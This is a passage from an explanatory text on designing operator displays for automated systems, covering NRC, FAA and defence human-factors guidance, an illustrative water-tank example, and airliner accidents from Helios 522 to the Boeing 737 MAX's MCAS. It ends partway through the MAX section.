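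Complacency probably carries over to real work, since most operators, like Parasuraman's participants, have other tasks competing for their attention. Its size in any particular control room is much harder to predict. Effects on situation awareness are the least settled, because studies of students and studies of nuclear operators have each found both improvements and declines, and researchers disagree about how to measure situation awareness.

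## How designers work out what to show the operator, 1994–2026

As the transparency experiments suggested, extra information helps mainly with particular decisions, so designers usually begin with the decisions the operator has to make. They list what the system does, work out what that leaves to the operator, and only then choose what to put on the screen. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711), first published in 1994 for reviewing the designs of new nuclear plants, describes this method in detail.

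In an invented example that is easier to follow than a reactor, a factory keeps 1,200 litres of cooling water in a tank, and its machines draw 40 litres a minute. A controller holds the level steady by adjusting a pump that can deliver up to 100 litres a minute. One operator looks after the tank, among many other duties.

### From functions to decisions

The designer starts by listing the system's functions, from its overall purpose down to single parts. In the NRC's example, keeping a reactor safe requires removing its heat. One way to do that is to pump in cold water while letting hot water out. This method depends on the pressure relief system, which in turn depends on a relief valve like the one that stuck at Three Mile Island.

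For each main function, the designer lists the signs that would show it is needed, available, operating, achieving its purpose and ready to stop. These signs can conflict, as they did for the auxiliary pumps at Three Mile Island.

Next, the designer assigns each function to people, to a machine or to both. The NRC accepts automation where the response must come within seconds, or where the action is very repetitive or must be very precise. It prefers people where the job requires judgement, or where doing the job keeps them aware enough to take over. This second reason partly answers Bainbridge's complaint that operators get whatever the designer could not automate. The NRC also counts monitoring the automation, noticing its failures and taking over from it as part of the operator's work. Designers then have to add up each person's duties, because one person may be unable to do several tasks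 together even if each is reasonable on its own.

The designer lists the states of every automatic function, what causes each change of state, and what the operator still has to decide. The tank's controller, for example, has four states.

| State | What causes it | What the operator has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Regulating | The controller is on and the pump has capacity to spare | Whether the inflow is normal and, if not, why |
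| At its limit | Holding the level would take more than 100 litres a minute | Whether to cut the machines' use of water or stop them |
| Without a level reading | The level sensor fails | Whether to run the pump by hand, and which other instrument to trust |
| Off | The pump fails, or someone switches the controller off | Whether to restart it or stop the machines |

A state diagram like the ones Rushby compared with pilots' mental models can supply the first two columns. The third takes more thought. A designer can easily leave its top row blank because the controller is working normally, and then nobody will think of displaying the inflow.

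### What each decision requires

To make these decisions, the operator may need to know what the controller is doing, why, what it will do next, what its limits are and how much margin remains. FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of the agency's 2003 design standard, similarly calls for automation that keeps users informed of its mode, intent, function and output, and tells them when it fails or degrades. It describes automation with poor feedback as "silent".

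Limits and margins are especially important when a controller is compensating for a fault. Suppose the tank springs a leak that grows by 10 litres a minute every hour.

| Hours since the leak began | Leak (litres a minute) | Inflow (litres a minute) | Pump capacity left (litres a minute) | Water in the tank (litres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 1,200 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 1,200 |
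| 4 | 40 | 80 | 20 | 1,200 |
| 6 | 60 | 100 | 0 | 1,200 |
| 7 | 70 | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| 8 | 80 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The level stays flat for six hours and then falls faster and faster. If *s* is the number of hours since the pump reached its limit, the shortfall has grown from zero to 10*s* litres a minute and has averaged 5*s*. Over 60*s* minutes the tank has therefore lost

5*s* × 60*s* = 300*s*² litres

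This comes to 300 litres after one hour and all 1,200 after two. A low-level alarm set at 900 litres would sound seven hours after the leak began, one hour before the tank is empty.

A display of the inflow would show a rise from 40 to 50 litres a minute within the first hour. It could also estimate when the pump will reach its limit, by dividing the capacity left by the rate at which the inflow is rising:

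50 ÷ 10 = 5 hours

The forecast could be wrong, since the leak might stop growing or suddenly get worse. But it gives the operator a reason to investigate while the machines still have enough water.

Whether a warning comes early enough depends on how long the operator needs. For important actions, the NRC asks applicants to calculate the time available from the behaviour of the plant and compare it with the time people need, plus a margin. The time people need has to include diagnosing the fault and choosing a response, as well as turning valves. If the factory's operator needs 90 minutes to find and isolate a leak, and the designer adds a margin of half an hour, the warning must come at least two hours before the tank is empty. The low-level alarm sounds only one hour before, which is too late even when the alarm works perfectly.

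### Steady display, alert or alarm

The designer then has to decide whether to present each piece of information as a steady display, an alert or an alarm. The operator can consult a steady display at any time. An alert draws attention to a change that the operator should look into fairly soon, and an alarm signals that the operator must act within a limited time.

The inflow belongs on a continuous display, as a graph of the past day with a line at 100 litres a minute. The graph makes a steady climb from 40 easy to see, whereas a single reading of 50 means little. The designer could add an alert that triggers when the inflow is 20 litres a minute above what the machines are using, which happens after two hours. An alarm could sound when the pump reaches its limit, leaving the operator exactly the two hours they need. Any new alarm also has to meet the limits on alarm rates that the process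 industries adopted after the Pembroke explosion.

Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, give similar advice. They recommend numbers, icons and pop-up messages for simple, predictable situations, and graphs that are always visible for complex and uncertain ones. They drew their fourteen guidelines from 120 articles and revised them after 21 practitioners used them to evaluate designs. That is some evidence that designers can apply the guidelines, but it does not show that operators do better with the resulting displays.

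### Ecological interface design

The inflow on the graph also rises when the machines use more water, so the operator may mistake a leak for higher demand on a busy afternoon, much as the crew at Three Mile Island explained away the hot pipe. With a meter on the pipe to the machines, the operator could tell a leak from higher demand, but only if they compared the two flows.

Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed ecological interface design around 1990. The designer works out what physical laws and limits the process must obey, then draws the measurements so that the operator can see these relationships, instead of giving each measurement its own dial. For a tank, the most useful law is that any water flowing in must either flow out or raise the level.

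The screen could show the inflow as a bar above the tank and the machines' use as a bar below it, with a line joining the ends of the bars. When the two flows are equal, the line is vertical and the level should be steady. An hour into the leak, the inflow is 50 and the machines are using 40, so the line slants and the level ought to be rising by 10 litres a minute. It is not rising, so the operator can infer that water is going somewhere else or that an instrument is wrong. If the machines had been using more water instead, both bars would have grown and the line would have stayed vertical.

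The same idea would have helped at Three Mile Island. A screen could have shown the water's pressure and temperature as a point on a graph, with a curve marking where water boils. The crew would then have seen the point move towards the curve and reach it.

The main attraction of this approach is that the designer does not have to foresee each fault. A crack, an open drain and a faulty meter all upset the balance, and so do combinations of faults that nobody has thought of. Jalaeian and colleagues make the related point that unexpected events should look different from expected ones if the layout of a display closely matches relationships in the world. The operator still has to find the cause, and the display needs enough sensors to show the balance.

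Ecological display design is harder to apply to an autopilot's modes. A programmer, not a law of nature, determined when the autopilot cancels an altitude limit, so pilots can learn that rule only from training or from a display of the mode logic. Ecological displays are therefore probably most useful where the operator supervises a physical process.

### Testing with operators and failures

Even a careful analysis can miss a decision or overestimate what people will notice, so designers have to test the resulting design. The FAA requires tests in both normal and failure modes, with representative users, before the system goes into service. The NRC is more specific about who should take part. It calls for licensed operators rather than instructors or engineers, and it excludes members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations, and crews chosen for their skill.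 The people running the final test must have had no part in the design.

The failures have to be realistic too. The NRC warns against choosing mostly textbook accidents or scenarios likely to turn out well. It asks for sudden bursts of activity after quiet periods, and for instrument failures. One example is a burst tube in a steam generator, which operators normally recognise by radiation in the steam circuit. If the radiation monitors have also failed, the crew must rely on slight changes in pressures and levels, each of which could have another cause.

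For the tank, a tester might start a leak during a busy hour and make the meter on the machines' supply read too high. The tester would record when the operator noticed, what the operator thought was wrong, and whether the repair finished in time. If most operators did nothing until the alarm sounded, the inflow graph would not be helping them catch the problem early, and the designer would have to change it and test again.

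Such tests probably make operators look more alert than they are at work. The NRC notes that participants may try to excel because they know somebody is watching. They also know something is likely to go wrong within the hour, whereas an operator on an ordinary night shift has good reason to expect that nothing will. A design that fails in the simulator is therefore very likely to fail at work, but passing is weaker evidence that a design will succeed there.

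### Nuclear plants

The current edition of NUREG-0711 is Revision 3, from November 2012. It divides a review into twelve parts, from managing the design programme to monitoring operators' performance once the plant is running. A companion guide, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara and Fleger, 2020), covers the details of the interface.

NUREG-0711 is non-binding guidance, but it incorporates binding requirements introduced after the Three Mile Island accident. Control rooms must show relief-valve position, core cooling and auxiliary feedwater flow. The guide adds that maintenance tags should not block operators' view of indications, as one did during the accident.

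In March 2026 the NRC approved Part 53, a new set of licensing rules that companies can choose instead of the existing ones (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). Its section on operators, *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* (eCFR), requires direct indication of valve position where a valve is important to safety, warnings both when the process approaches a limit and when it exceeds one, and displays that can show trends "on demand". A trend on demand would have been little use to the operator of the leaking tank, who had no reason to ask for it while the level was steady. The warning about approaching limits would help if the designer counted the pump's capacity as a limit.

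Some of the new reactors may have no conventional control room and few or no operators on site. The NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) acknowledges that NUREG-0711 was meant for large water-cooled reactors, and tells staff how to choose which parts of a design need a full review. This saves effort on simple plants, but a reviewer could miss something if the applicant is wrong about which human actions matter. The NRC partly anticipates this, saying that staff should check the applicant's reasoning even when it concludes that no human action is important.

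### Defence and space

The US armed forces cover similar ground through human-systems integration. According to *User-in-the-Loop or User-Out-of-the-Loop* (Ratanaphruks, 2026), the scope of the Defense Department's 2022 instruction 5000.95 includes equipment, staffing, training, safety, living conditions and protection from attack. The department's *Human Systems Integration Guidebook* (2022) accompanies the instruction. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* shows no newer version of the instruction between November 2024 and April 2026. NASA set out its own version of the method in a 2021 handbook.

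Defence officials have also begun to measure how ready a technology is for people to use. Engineers have long rated technical maturity on a scale of readiness levels that NASA invented in the 1970s, but a technology can be mature before anyone is able to operate it. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *2025 NDAA Directs DOD to Report HRL Levels for All Major Programs* (2025), Congress told the Department of Defense to report a human readiness level for every major programme, a requirement the society had lobbied for. The department adopted a standard for these levels in August 2025, and its *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025) describes the earlier lack of such a measure as a critical gap.

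### Airliners

The main rule for airliners is 14 CFR 25.1302, which the FAA adopted in May 2013. The Department of Transportation's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* gives its purpose as minimising design-related errors by pilots and helping them detect and manage the errors they do make. The rule had not changed as of August 2026, according to eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, and the FAA's 2013 guidance on how to comply was still in force.

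The manufacturer must show that trained pilots can safely do every task the equipment is meant for. The controls and information must be clear, unambiguous and precise enough for the task, and pilots must be able to reach and use them as quickly as it demands. The equipment must behave predictably and let pilots intervene. As far as practicable, it must also help them manage the mistakes they can reasonably be expected to make in service. The manufacturer does not have to plan for sabotage, recklessness or clumsy manual flying. A separate rule, 14 CFR 25.1322, covers alerts.

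The A320's descent window, where "-33" and "-3.3" meant very different things, would be hard to defend as clear and unambiguous. The MD-88's altitude limit, which vanished when the autopilot began to level off, would raise doubts about predictability. But 25.1302 sets goals without specifying any particular display, so much depends on how the manufacturer argues its case. The rule requires that pilots be able to tell what effect their actions have only "if awareness is required for safe operation", and someone has to judge when it is. It also assumes that pilots are "trained in" the equipment's use, so a gap in training can undermine a display that would otherwise comply.

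### Too much information

A common objection is that operators already have too much to look at. If every automatic function displays its state, reasons, plans and margins, operators may miss the important item among the rest, as they did in the alarm floods at Three Mile Island and Pembroke.

The method partly guards against this, because each item must support a decision. NUREG-0711 treats a display or control that no task requires as a design fault, just like a missing one, because it adds clutter and may distract people from the right one. Reviewers first have to check that the item is unnecessary, since the list of tasks may be incomplete. Good layout also helps. The tank's two bars and a line show more than three separate dials would, and take less effort to read.

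This reply only partly answers the objection, because even if each of 500 displays supports some decision, the operator may still be unable to find the right one in time. The analysis examines tasks mostly one at a time, but overload comes from all of them together. Only a test of the whole control room during a busy failure can show whether there are too many displays, and by then designers are often reluctant to remove any.

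### Operators who arrive too late

Others object that the method works less well in practice than in theory, because operators often see the design too late to change it. Ratanaphruks, who studies US defence software, finds that the software is still often hard to use, although policies have required early attention to users for years. Some soldiers have reported using commercial tools alongside the official ones because the commercial tools work better.

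Ratanaphruks suggests several likely reasons. Contracts often do not ask for work with users, so a company that includes it makes its bid more expensive. Formal reviews are too infrequent to influence constantly changing software. Large contractors also tend to put their human-factors specialists in compliance departments, where they have little say in the design. These explanations are plausible, though they come mostly from earlier research rather than a comparison of projects. Another policy from the department would not, alone, fix any of these problems.

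Designers should involve operators several times, starting before there is a design. The NRC asks applicants to interview people who run similar plants about their alarms, displays and past failures. When a plant replaces an old panel, designers should also look at the notes and reminders operators stuck on it, because these show where the panel did not meet their needs. During development, operators can try out rough versions while changes are still cheap. The US Army has done this with its artillery software by bringing soldiers into regular development cycles.

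The final test needs different operators, because those who helped with the design know it too well and may want it to succeed. Most of the design is fixed by then, so if no operator has used the system before, the developer will be strongly tempted to deal with any problems the test reveals by adding a paragraph to the training manual rather than changing the design.

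## Airliners whose automation failed or changed mode without a clear warning, 2005–2013

Even well-tested cockpits can contain indications that confuse a crew in service. Between 2005 and 2013, four airliners crashed after qualified pilots misunderstood a warning or what the automation was doing. The indications failed them in different ways:

- **Absent:** something goes wrong and nothing tells the operator.
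- **Ambiguous:** one signal stands for two different conditions.
- **Misleading:** the signal gives a false picture or encourages the wrong action.
- **Unnoticed:** the display is correct and distinct, but the operator does not take it in.

The remedies differ too. A new light may cure an absent indication, but the added clutter may make an unnoticed one worse.

### Helios 522: one horn for two faults

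Airliners pump air into the cabin because the air at cruising height is too thin to keep people conscious. On 14 August 2005, a Boeing 737-300 of the Cypriot airline Helios took off from Larnaca with its pressurisation system set to manual. An engineer had not returned the switch to automatic after an overnight leak test. A green light showed the manual setting, but the pilots missed it in three rounds of checks, according to the Greek investigators' report (AAIASB, *Aircraft Accident Report Helios Airways Flight HCY522*, 2006).

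About five minutes after take-off, as the aircraft climbed through 12,040 feet, the cabin altitude reached 10,000 feet and a horn sounded. The same horn warned of incorrect take-off settings, such as badly set flaps. The take-off warning sounds only on the ground, so in principle the crew could have ruled it out. But pilots hear the take-off warning whenever they test it before a flight, and most never lose cabin pressure in their careers.

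The crew pulled back the throttles for a few seconds, as a pilot would after a take-off warning. They should have put on oxygen masks and stopped climbing. At about 16,000 feet the captain radioed the airline to report a take-off configuration warning and an equipment cooling problem.

At about 17,000 feet a general caution light came on, which meant the pilots should check the overhead panel. By then the thin air was cooling the electronics poorly, and the passengers' oxygen masks had dropped or were about to. Each problem had its own light on the overhead panel, but both triggered the same caution light. The crew left the caution light on for 53 seconds, so the second problem could not trigger it again during that time. The captain concentrated on the cooling, and when an engineer on the ground asked whether the pressurisation was set to automatic, he asked in reply where the cooling system's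 circuit breakers were.

His last transmission ended at 28,900 feet, less than eight minutes after the horn began. The pilots lost consciousness, and the autopilot flew the aircraft to Athens, where it circled until it ran out of fuel and crashed, killing all 121 people on board.

Two different sounds, or a labelled light for each fault, would have told the crew which warning they were hearing. The cockpit had a cabin-altitude dial right beside the button for silencing the horn, but only a pilot who already suspected a pressurisation problem would have looked at it.

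The AAIASB also gave much of the responsibility to the crew, who had missed the switch, coordinated poorly and never put on their masks. Over five years, instructors had repeatedly noted that the first officer had trouble with checklists and tended to lose confidence in abnormal situations. The investigators also criticised the airline's management and the Cypriot regulator.

Other crews had confused the two warnings before. In December 2004 NASA's incident-reporting office sent Boeing an account by a pilot whose crew had started investigating the wrong fault. He thought they might have continued until they passed out if the first officer had not remembered the horn's other meaning. Irish investigators had earlier asked for a separate warning light, and Boeing had replied in 2003 that it had no plans to offer one. A review after the accident found 74 pressurisation incidents between 1998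 and 2004 in which the horn had sounded. Crews could evidently recover despite the shared horn, but in 29 of these incidents the passenger masks had also dropped, which happens only when the cabin altitude passes about 14,000 feet.

### Turkish Airlines 1951: a throttle that closed too early

The Boeing 737-800 that approached Amsterdam on 25 February 2009 had two radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. The left one read −8 feet, but the crew got no alert because the equipment did not detect that the reading was false. The active autopilot used the height from the right altimeter, which was correct, but the automatic throttle used the height from the left.

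As the aircraft left 2,000 feet, the automatic throttle went into "retard flare", a mode that cuts the engines to idle for touchdown and normally comes on below 27 feet. The display showed only "RETARD". Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, points out that an ordinary descent mode also appeared as "RETARD". In the descent mode, the throttle would normally have resumed protecting the aircraft's speed.

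The crew wanted the engines at idle just then. Air traffic control had turned them towards the runway so late that they had to slow down and lose height together. For 70 seconds the aircraft did what they expected. Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) describes what followed:

| Height | What happened |
|---|---|
| 750 feet | The speed fell below the selected 144 knots |
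| Between 750 and 460 feet | At 126 knots, the frame of the speed display changed colour and flashed |
| 460 feet | The control column shook to warn of a stall, in which the wings no longer give enough lift |
| About 350 feet | The throttles were fully forward, nine seconds after the shaking began, but the aircraft had already stalled |

The first officer pushed the throttles forward at once. The captain then took over, which apparently interrupted the push, and the automatic throttle was still on and pulled the throttles back to idle. Nine people died, including all three pilots.

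The pilots knew that the left altimeter was faulty. Dekker argues that they had good reason to think this harmless, because the right autopilot had its own altimeter and neither Boeing's manuals nor their training explained which altimeter the throttle used. The Dutch Safety Board agrees that they could not have known. The two altimeters disagreed by up to 2,000 feet, so a simple comparison would have revealed the fault and could have triggered an alert. Different labels for the two "RETARD" modes would also have helped, but only if the pilots knew what each mode did.

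The Dutch Safety Board nevertheless found that the crew had failed to watch their speed and had not recovered correctly from the stall. The airline's rules required them to abandon the landing if they were not fully prepared by 1,000 feet, but they were still working through the landing checklist below that height. The first officer was in training on the route, so a third pilot was there partly to catch what the others missed, but he was busy with messages to and from the cabin crew. The captain might not have practised recovering from an approaching stall for years, because European rules required it only when a pilot qualified on a new type of aircraft.

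Dekker found no persuasive evidence that the approach was rushed or that the crew had stopped working together. In his account, the crew had to notice that the aircraft had not stopped slowing down when it should have. It is hard to notice that something has not happened, as the vanished landing guidance in Sarter and Woods's simulator showed. But this difficulty only partly explains the last half-minute, when the frame was flashing and the nose was rising well above its normal angle. The 1,000-foot rule exists because crews cannot do all their preparation and watch everything at once, and following it would probably have saved the flight. Dekker is more convincing when he objects to the advice that pilots should watch the machine more closely, on the grounds that a single faulty altimeter could still start the same sequence.

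Boeing had considered this failure in 2004, after two flights on which the throttles had closed at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. It concluded that there was no safety problem, partly because it judged that pilots had enough warnings to step in. Boeing was relying on pilots as the last line of defence, but it had poor information on how often it did so. Turkish Airlines received 550 safety reports from its pilots in 2008, and none mentioned the altimeters, although recorded flight data showed many more faults than pilots had reported. Crews may see little reason to report a fault that disappears after they have dealt with it, and the manufacturer then underestimates how often it depends on them.

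### Air France 447: the warning that stopped during the stall

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected because the speed readings no longer agreed. The flight controls also changed to a backup mode that lacked the usual protection against stalling.

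It was obvious to the crew that something had failed. The procedure for unreliable airspeed is essentially to hold a known nose angle and engine power until the readings recover, which they did after about a minute. Instead, the pilot flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute to about 38,000 feet, losing speed.

A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, becomes too large, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The stall warning began at 2:10:51 and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. FlightGlobal reports from the recorder data that the pilot flying mostly kept commanding the nose up. The warning then stopped, just as the captain returned from his rest break. The aircraft was passing about 35,000 feet again and falling at roughly 10,000 feet a minute.

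The aircraft was still stalled. ATC Network's *Initial accident investigation report on the Airbus A330-203 flight AF 447*, a reprint of an early note by the French investigators, gives the reason. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the aircraft's computers treated the angle of attack as invalid and ignored it. The rule makes sense on a runway, where there is too little airflow to line up the sensor. In effect, the warning needed two conditions:

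angle of attack too large **and** measured speed of at least 60 knots

The probes point forward, but the air was now coming steeply from below, so they measured much less than the aircraft's true speed.

| What the aircraft was doing | Angle of attack | Measured speed | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing, then starting to fall | Too large | Above 60 knots | Sounds |
| Falling with the nose held up | About 40 degrees | Below 60 knots | Silent |
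| Falling after the pilot lowers the nose | Smaller, but still too large | Above 60 knots again | Sounds |

About half a minute after the stall warning stopped, the pilot lowered the nose and the warning sounded again. A pilot relying on the sound alone would have concluded that lowering the nose caused the stall and raising it corrected the problem. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing all 228 people on board.

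Nobody knows what the pilots believed, but AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that they never mentioned the stall warning and that the cockpit did not directly display the angle of attack. An angle-of-attack display might have shown them that the aircraft was still stalled when the warning stopped, but only if the computers had kept using the sensor below 60 knots. A simpler change would have been to keep the warning on, once it had started in flight, until there was valid evidence that the stall was over.

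FlightGlobal quotes someone at Airbus who thought the stall was obvious after 54 seconds of continuous warning, while Air France and a pilots' union argued that the alarm had confused the crew. The alarm's later silence cannot explain why the pilot first raised the nose or kept it up during those 54 seconds. But it could well have discouraged him from lowering the nose later, and it left the captain without the clearest clue when he entered the cockpit. The alarm's logic therefore probably reduced the chance of recovery, but it did not start the stall.

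BEA's *Final Report* (2012), a presentation by the French investigators, lists the blocked probes first in the sequence of causes, followed by the control inputs that destabilised the aircraft and the crew's failure to connect the loss of airspeed readings with the right procedure. The investigators also found that training had not prepared the pilots for this failure at high altitude.

A French lower court acquitted Air France and Airbus in 2023, but in May 2026 an appeals court convicted both of manslaughter, finding them "solely and entirely responsible" (The Standard, *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*). The presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes in which the pilots acted. Airbus was accused of doing too little to warn airlines about the probes, and Air France of not training its crews for icing (Associated Press, *Brazilian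 grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty*, 2026). Both companies said they would appeal. Even if the ruling on their legal responsibility stands, it does not contradict the finding that the pilot's inputs caused the stall, because a company can be responsible for leaving a crew unprepared.

### Asiana 214: a mode that nobody noticed

A Boeing 777 hit a seawall at San Francisco on 6 July 2013 (NTSB, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall*, 2014). The crew were too high on a visual approach. According to SKYbrary's *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013 (LOC HF FIRE AW)*, the pilot flying chose an autopilot mode to descend faster, but the aircraft began to climb because it was below the altitude selected on the panel. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles to idle, which put the automatic throttle into "HOLD", a mode in which it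 no longer controlled the speed. No sensor had failed and the display showed the right mode, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

Airline pilots wanted such a mode because on older aircraft they had to disengage the automatic throttle to change engine power temporarily, according to Cox, an investigator who worked on the case. In the newer mode, they can override the automatic throttle by moving the levers. The label "hold" may have been confusing, since it could suggest that the system is holding the speed.

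The crew nearly restored speed control by accident. Each pilot had a flight director, which shows steering guidance. If both flight directors had been off at the same time while the autopilot was off, the automatic throttle would have reset to control the speed. NTSB slides show that the two were never off together, and that Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention the pilots' informal practice of switching them off and on again.

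The aircraft passed through the correct glide path at about 500 feet, descending at 1,200 feet a minute with the engines at idle. Nobody made the required call at that height. The pilot monitoring the approach said "speed" at 90 feet, when it was down to 110 knots, and added power too late. At that rate of descent, the crew had about 20 seconds between the two heights:

(500 − 90) ÷ 1,200 ≈ 0.34 minutes

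In the Asiana crash, 99 per cent of the people on board survived. According to GBH's *NTSB too much technology too little training caused Asiana crash* (2014), the airline said the pilots had reasonably believed the automatic throttle would keep the aircraft fast enough. The NTSB said the probable cause was the crew's mismanagement of the descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and the delay in abandoning the landing. It also found that a mode error was more likely because the system was complex and Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had explained it inadequately.

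As with the descent window in the Air Inter 148 accident, the information was displayed but did not get the crew's attention. A low-altitude alert that the throttles were at idle and speed control was off would have made the danger clear, even to a pilot who did not remember what "HOLD" meant.

### Would better indications have been enough?

Several of these flights had more than one kind of indication fault.

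| Flight | Main indication faults | Would a better indication alone have saved it? |
|---|---|---|
| Helios 522 | Ambiguous horn; unnoticed green light | Probably |
| Turkish Airlines 1951 | No altimeter alert; ambiguous "RETARD"; unnoticed low speed | Probably, if early and loud |
| Air France 447 | No angle-of-attack display; misleading silence | Doubtful |
| Asiana 214 | Unnoticed "HOLD" and low speed | Possibly |

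The case for a clearer warning is strongest for Helios. The crew reacted to the horn within seconds and could still think for several minutes, so a light marked "cabin altitude" would have directed them to the right problem. They overlooked other lights, but none of those both appeared with the horn and explained it.

At Amsterdam, a spoken warning when the speed first fell below 144 knots would have given the crew about 24 seconds more than the shaking control column did. That would probably have been enough even with a clumsy recovery. A system that compared the two altimeters and ignored the false reading would have been better still, because the pilots would not have had to notice anything. Asiana argued that the automatic throttle should have kept maintaining the speed after the pilot pulled the levers back. This might have prevented the accident, but an automatic throttle that overrides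 the pilot can also be dangerous, as it was for the captain at Amsterdam.

A better warning at San Francisco would have had less time to work, and the crew should already have abandoned the landing by then. Over the Atlantic, the pilots did not respond correctly even while the alarm was working. They would have needed enough practice in high-altitude flying to recognise a stall and trust the warning. Better probes could have prevented the emergency.

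Better crew performance could also have saved every one of these flights, so finding a bad indication doesn't show that it was the only cause or that correcting it would have been enough. The indications still matter, because an airline can't count on every crew performing well when a sensor fails.

### What changed afterwards

FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Model 737-100, -200, -200C, -300, -400* (2011) addressed the problem with the Helios horn by giving airlines 36 months to fit older 737s with separate warning lights for cabin altitude and take-off configuration. The FAA estimated the cost at only $4,438 an aircraft, or about $3.3 million for the American fleet. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; the Boeing Company* (2013) required warning lights on newer models. Boeing also changed its maintenance manual so that engineers would return the pressurisation switch to automatic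 after a leak test.

The lights depend on working sensors and wiring. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2012) ordered a second pressure switch after one crew lost pressurisation and heard no warning. AIN's *FAA Calls For Boeing 737 Cabin Pressure Switch Inspections* (2021) reports that the agency ordered inspections because both switches could fail, leaving crews with no warning, which is potentially worse than an ambiguous one. The FAA (2025) warned that a wiring error on some 737s could make the new lights come on falsely.

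The system does sometimes work as intended. When a 737 lost cabin pressure near Edinburgh in May 2025, the pilots understood the warning, put on their masks and made an emergency descent, according to Britain's AAIB. They then found that both air-conditioning switches were off, a wrong setting they had missed earlier.

After Air France 447, regulators changed the rules for airspeed sensors and pilot training, the Associated Press reports. The French investigators called for more realistic simulators, better instruments and a review of stall warnings at very low speeds, according to Flying. In a pilots' forum, Owain Glyndwr and DozyWannabe (2012) discussed a European certification rule that a stall warning, once started, must continue until the angle of attack has fallen to about the angle at which it began. That rule directly addresses the silence of the A330's stall warning, but a rule for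 certifying new designs does not by itself change aircraft already in service.

The Dutch Safety Board recommended regular practice in stall recovery, an improved automatic throttle and a study of spoken or other audible low-speed warnings. It had commissioned Dekker's study but did not publish it until more than a decade after the crash, a day after a New York Times investigation revealed the findings. The newspaper's article *A Decade Later, Dutch Officials Publish a Study Critical of Boeing* described them as relevant to two later crashes of Boeing 737 MAXs, which together killed 346 people.

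## The Boeing 737 MAX and what its designers assumed about pilots, 2011–2026

At Amsterdam, a faulty altimeter caused the throttles of a Boeing 737 to close while a second altimeter gave the correct height. The 737 MAX, Boeing's next version of the aircraft, had a similar weakness in MCAS, software that could do more harm. If one sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly, and Boeing relied on the pilots to stop it. A Lion Air crew did so in October 2018, but the same aircraft crashed on its next flight. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed the following March.

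### How MCAS worked

In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient A320, and Boeing believed it had no time to design a competitor from scratch, so it decided to put larger engines on the existing 737. The 737 dates from 1967, when passengers often boarded by stairs, and it sits so low that its engines already hung only 17 inches (43 cm) above the ground. Boeing therefore mounted the new engines further forward and higher up, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

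In that position the engines tended to raise the nose further when the angle of attack was already large, which brought the aircraft closer to a stall. In one tight turn that the FAA requires manufacturers to test, they also made the control column's resistance slacken as pilots pulled on it, when it should have changed smoothly. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, found that they did not solve the problem, and turned to software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

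MCAS acted on the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Pilots normally raise or lower the nose by pulling or pushing the column, which moves a hinged flap at the back of the stabiliser. To avoid holding the column against a steady force, they can tilt the whole stabiliser with an electric motor, an adjustment called trim. Two cutout switches disconnect the motor, and the pilots must then turn a wheel by hand to trim.

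MCAS used the same motor. It became active when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). It then tilted the stabiliser to lower the nose, and reversed the movement once the angle had fallen. Pilots could stop or reverse it at any time with the trim switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle was still above the threshold five seconds after they stopped trimming, MCAS lowered the nose again.

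The MAX had two angle-of-attack vanes, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. A vane reading 20 degrees too high could still read too high after the nose had dropped, so MCAS could push the nose down again. At first MCAS worked only at higher speeds. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser further.

### Three flights

On all three flights that the NTSB examined, the captain's angle-of-attack vane read far higher than the first officer's. The false reading suggested that the aircraft was about to stall, so the captain's stick shaker began to vibrate the control column as the aircraft took off. Because the aircraft's computers also used the angle of attack to calculate airspeed and altitude, the captain's figures for both were too low, and the messages IAS DISAGREE and ALT DISAGREE appeared.

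| | Lion Air, previous flight | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 28 October 2018 | 29 October 2018 | 10 March 2019 |
| Difference between the vanes | About 20° | About 20° | Up to 59° |
| Alerts | Stick shaker, IAS DISAGREE, ALT DISAGREE | The same | The same, and a Master Caution |
| Automatic nose-down pushes | Several | More than 20 | 4 |
| Main response | Disconnected the trim motor and trimmed by hand | Countered the pushes with the trim switches | Disconnected the motor, then apparently reconnected it |
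| Outcome | Landed safely | All 189 people died | All 157 people died |

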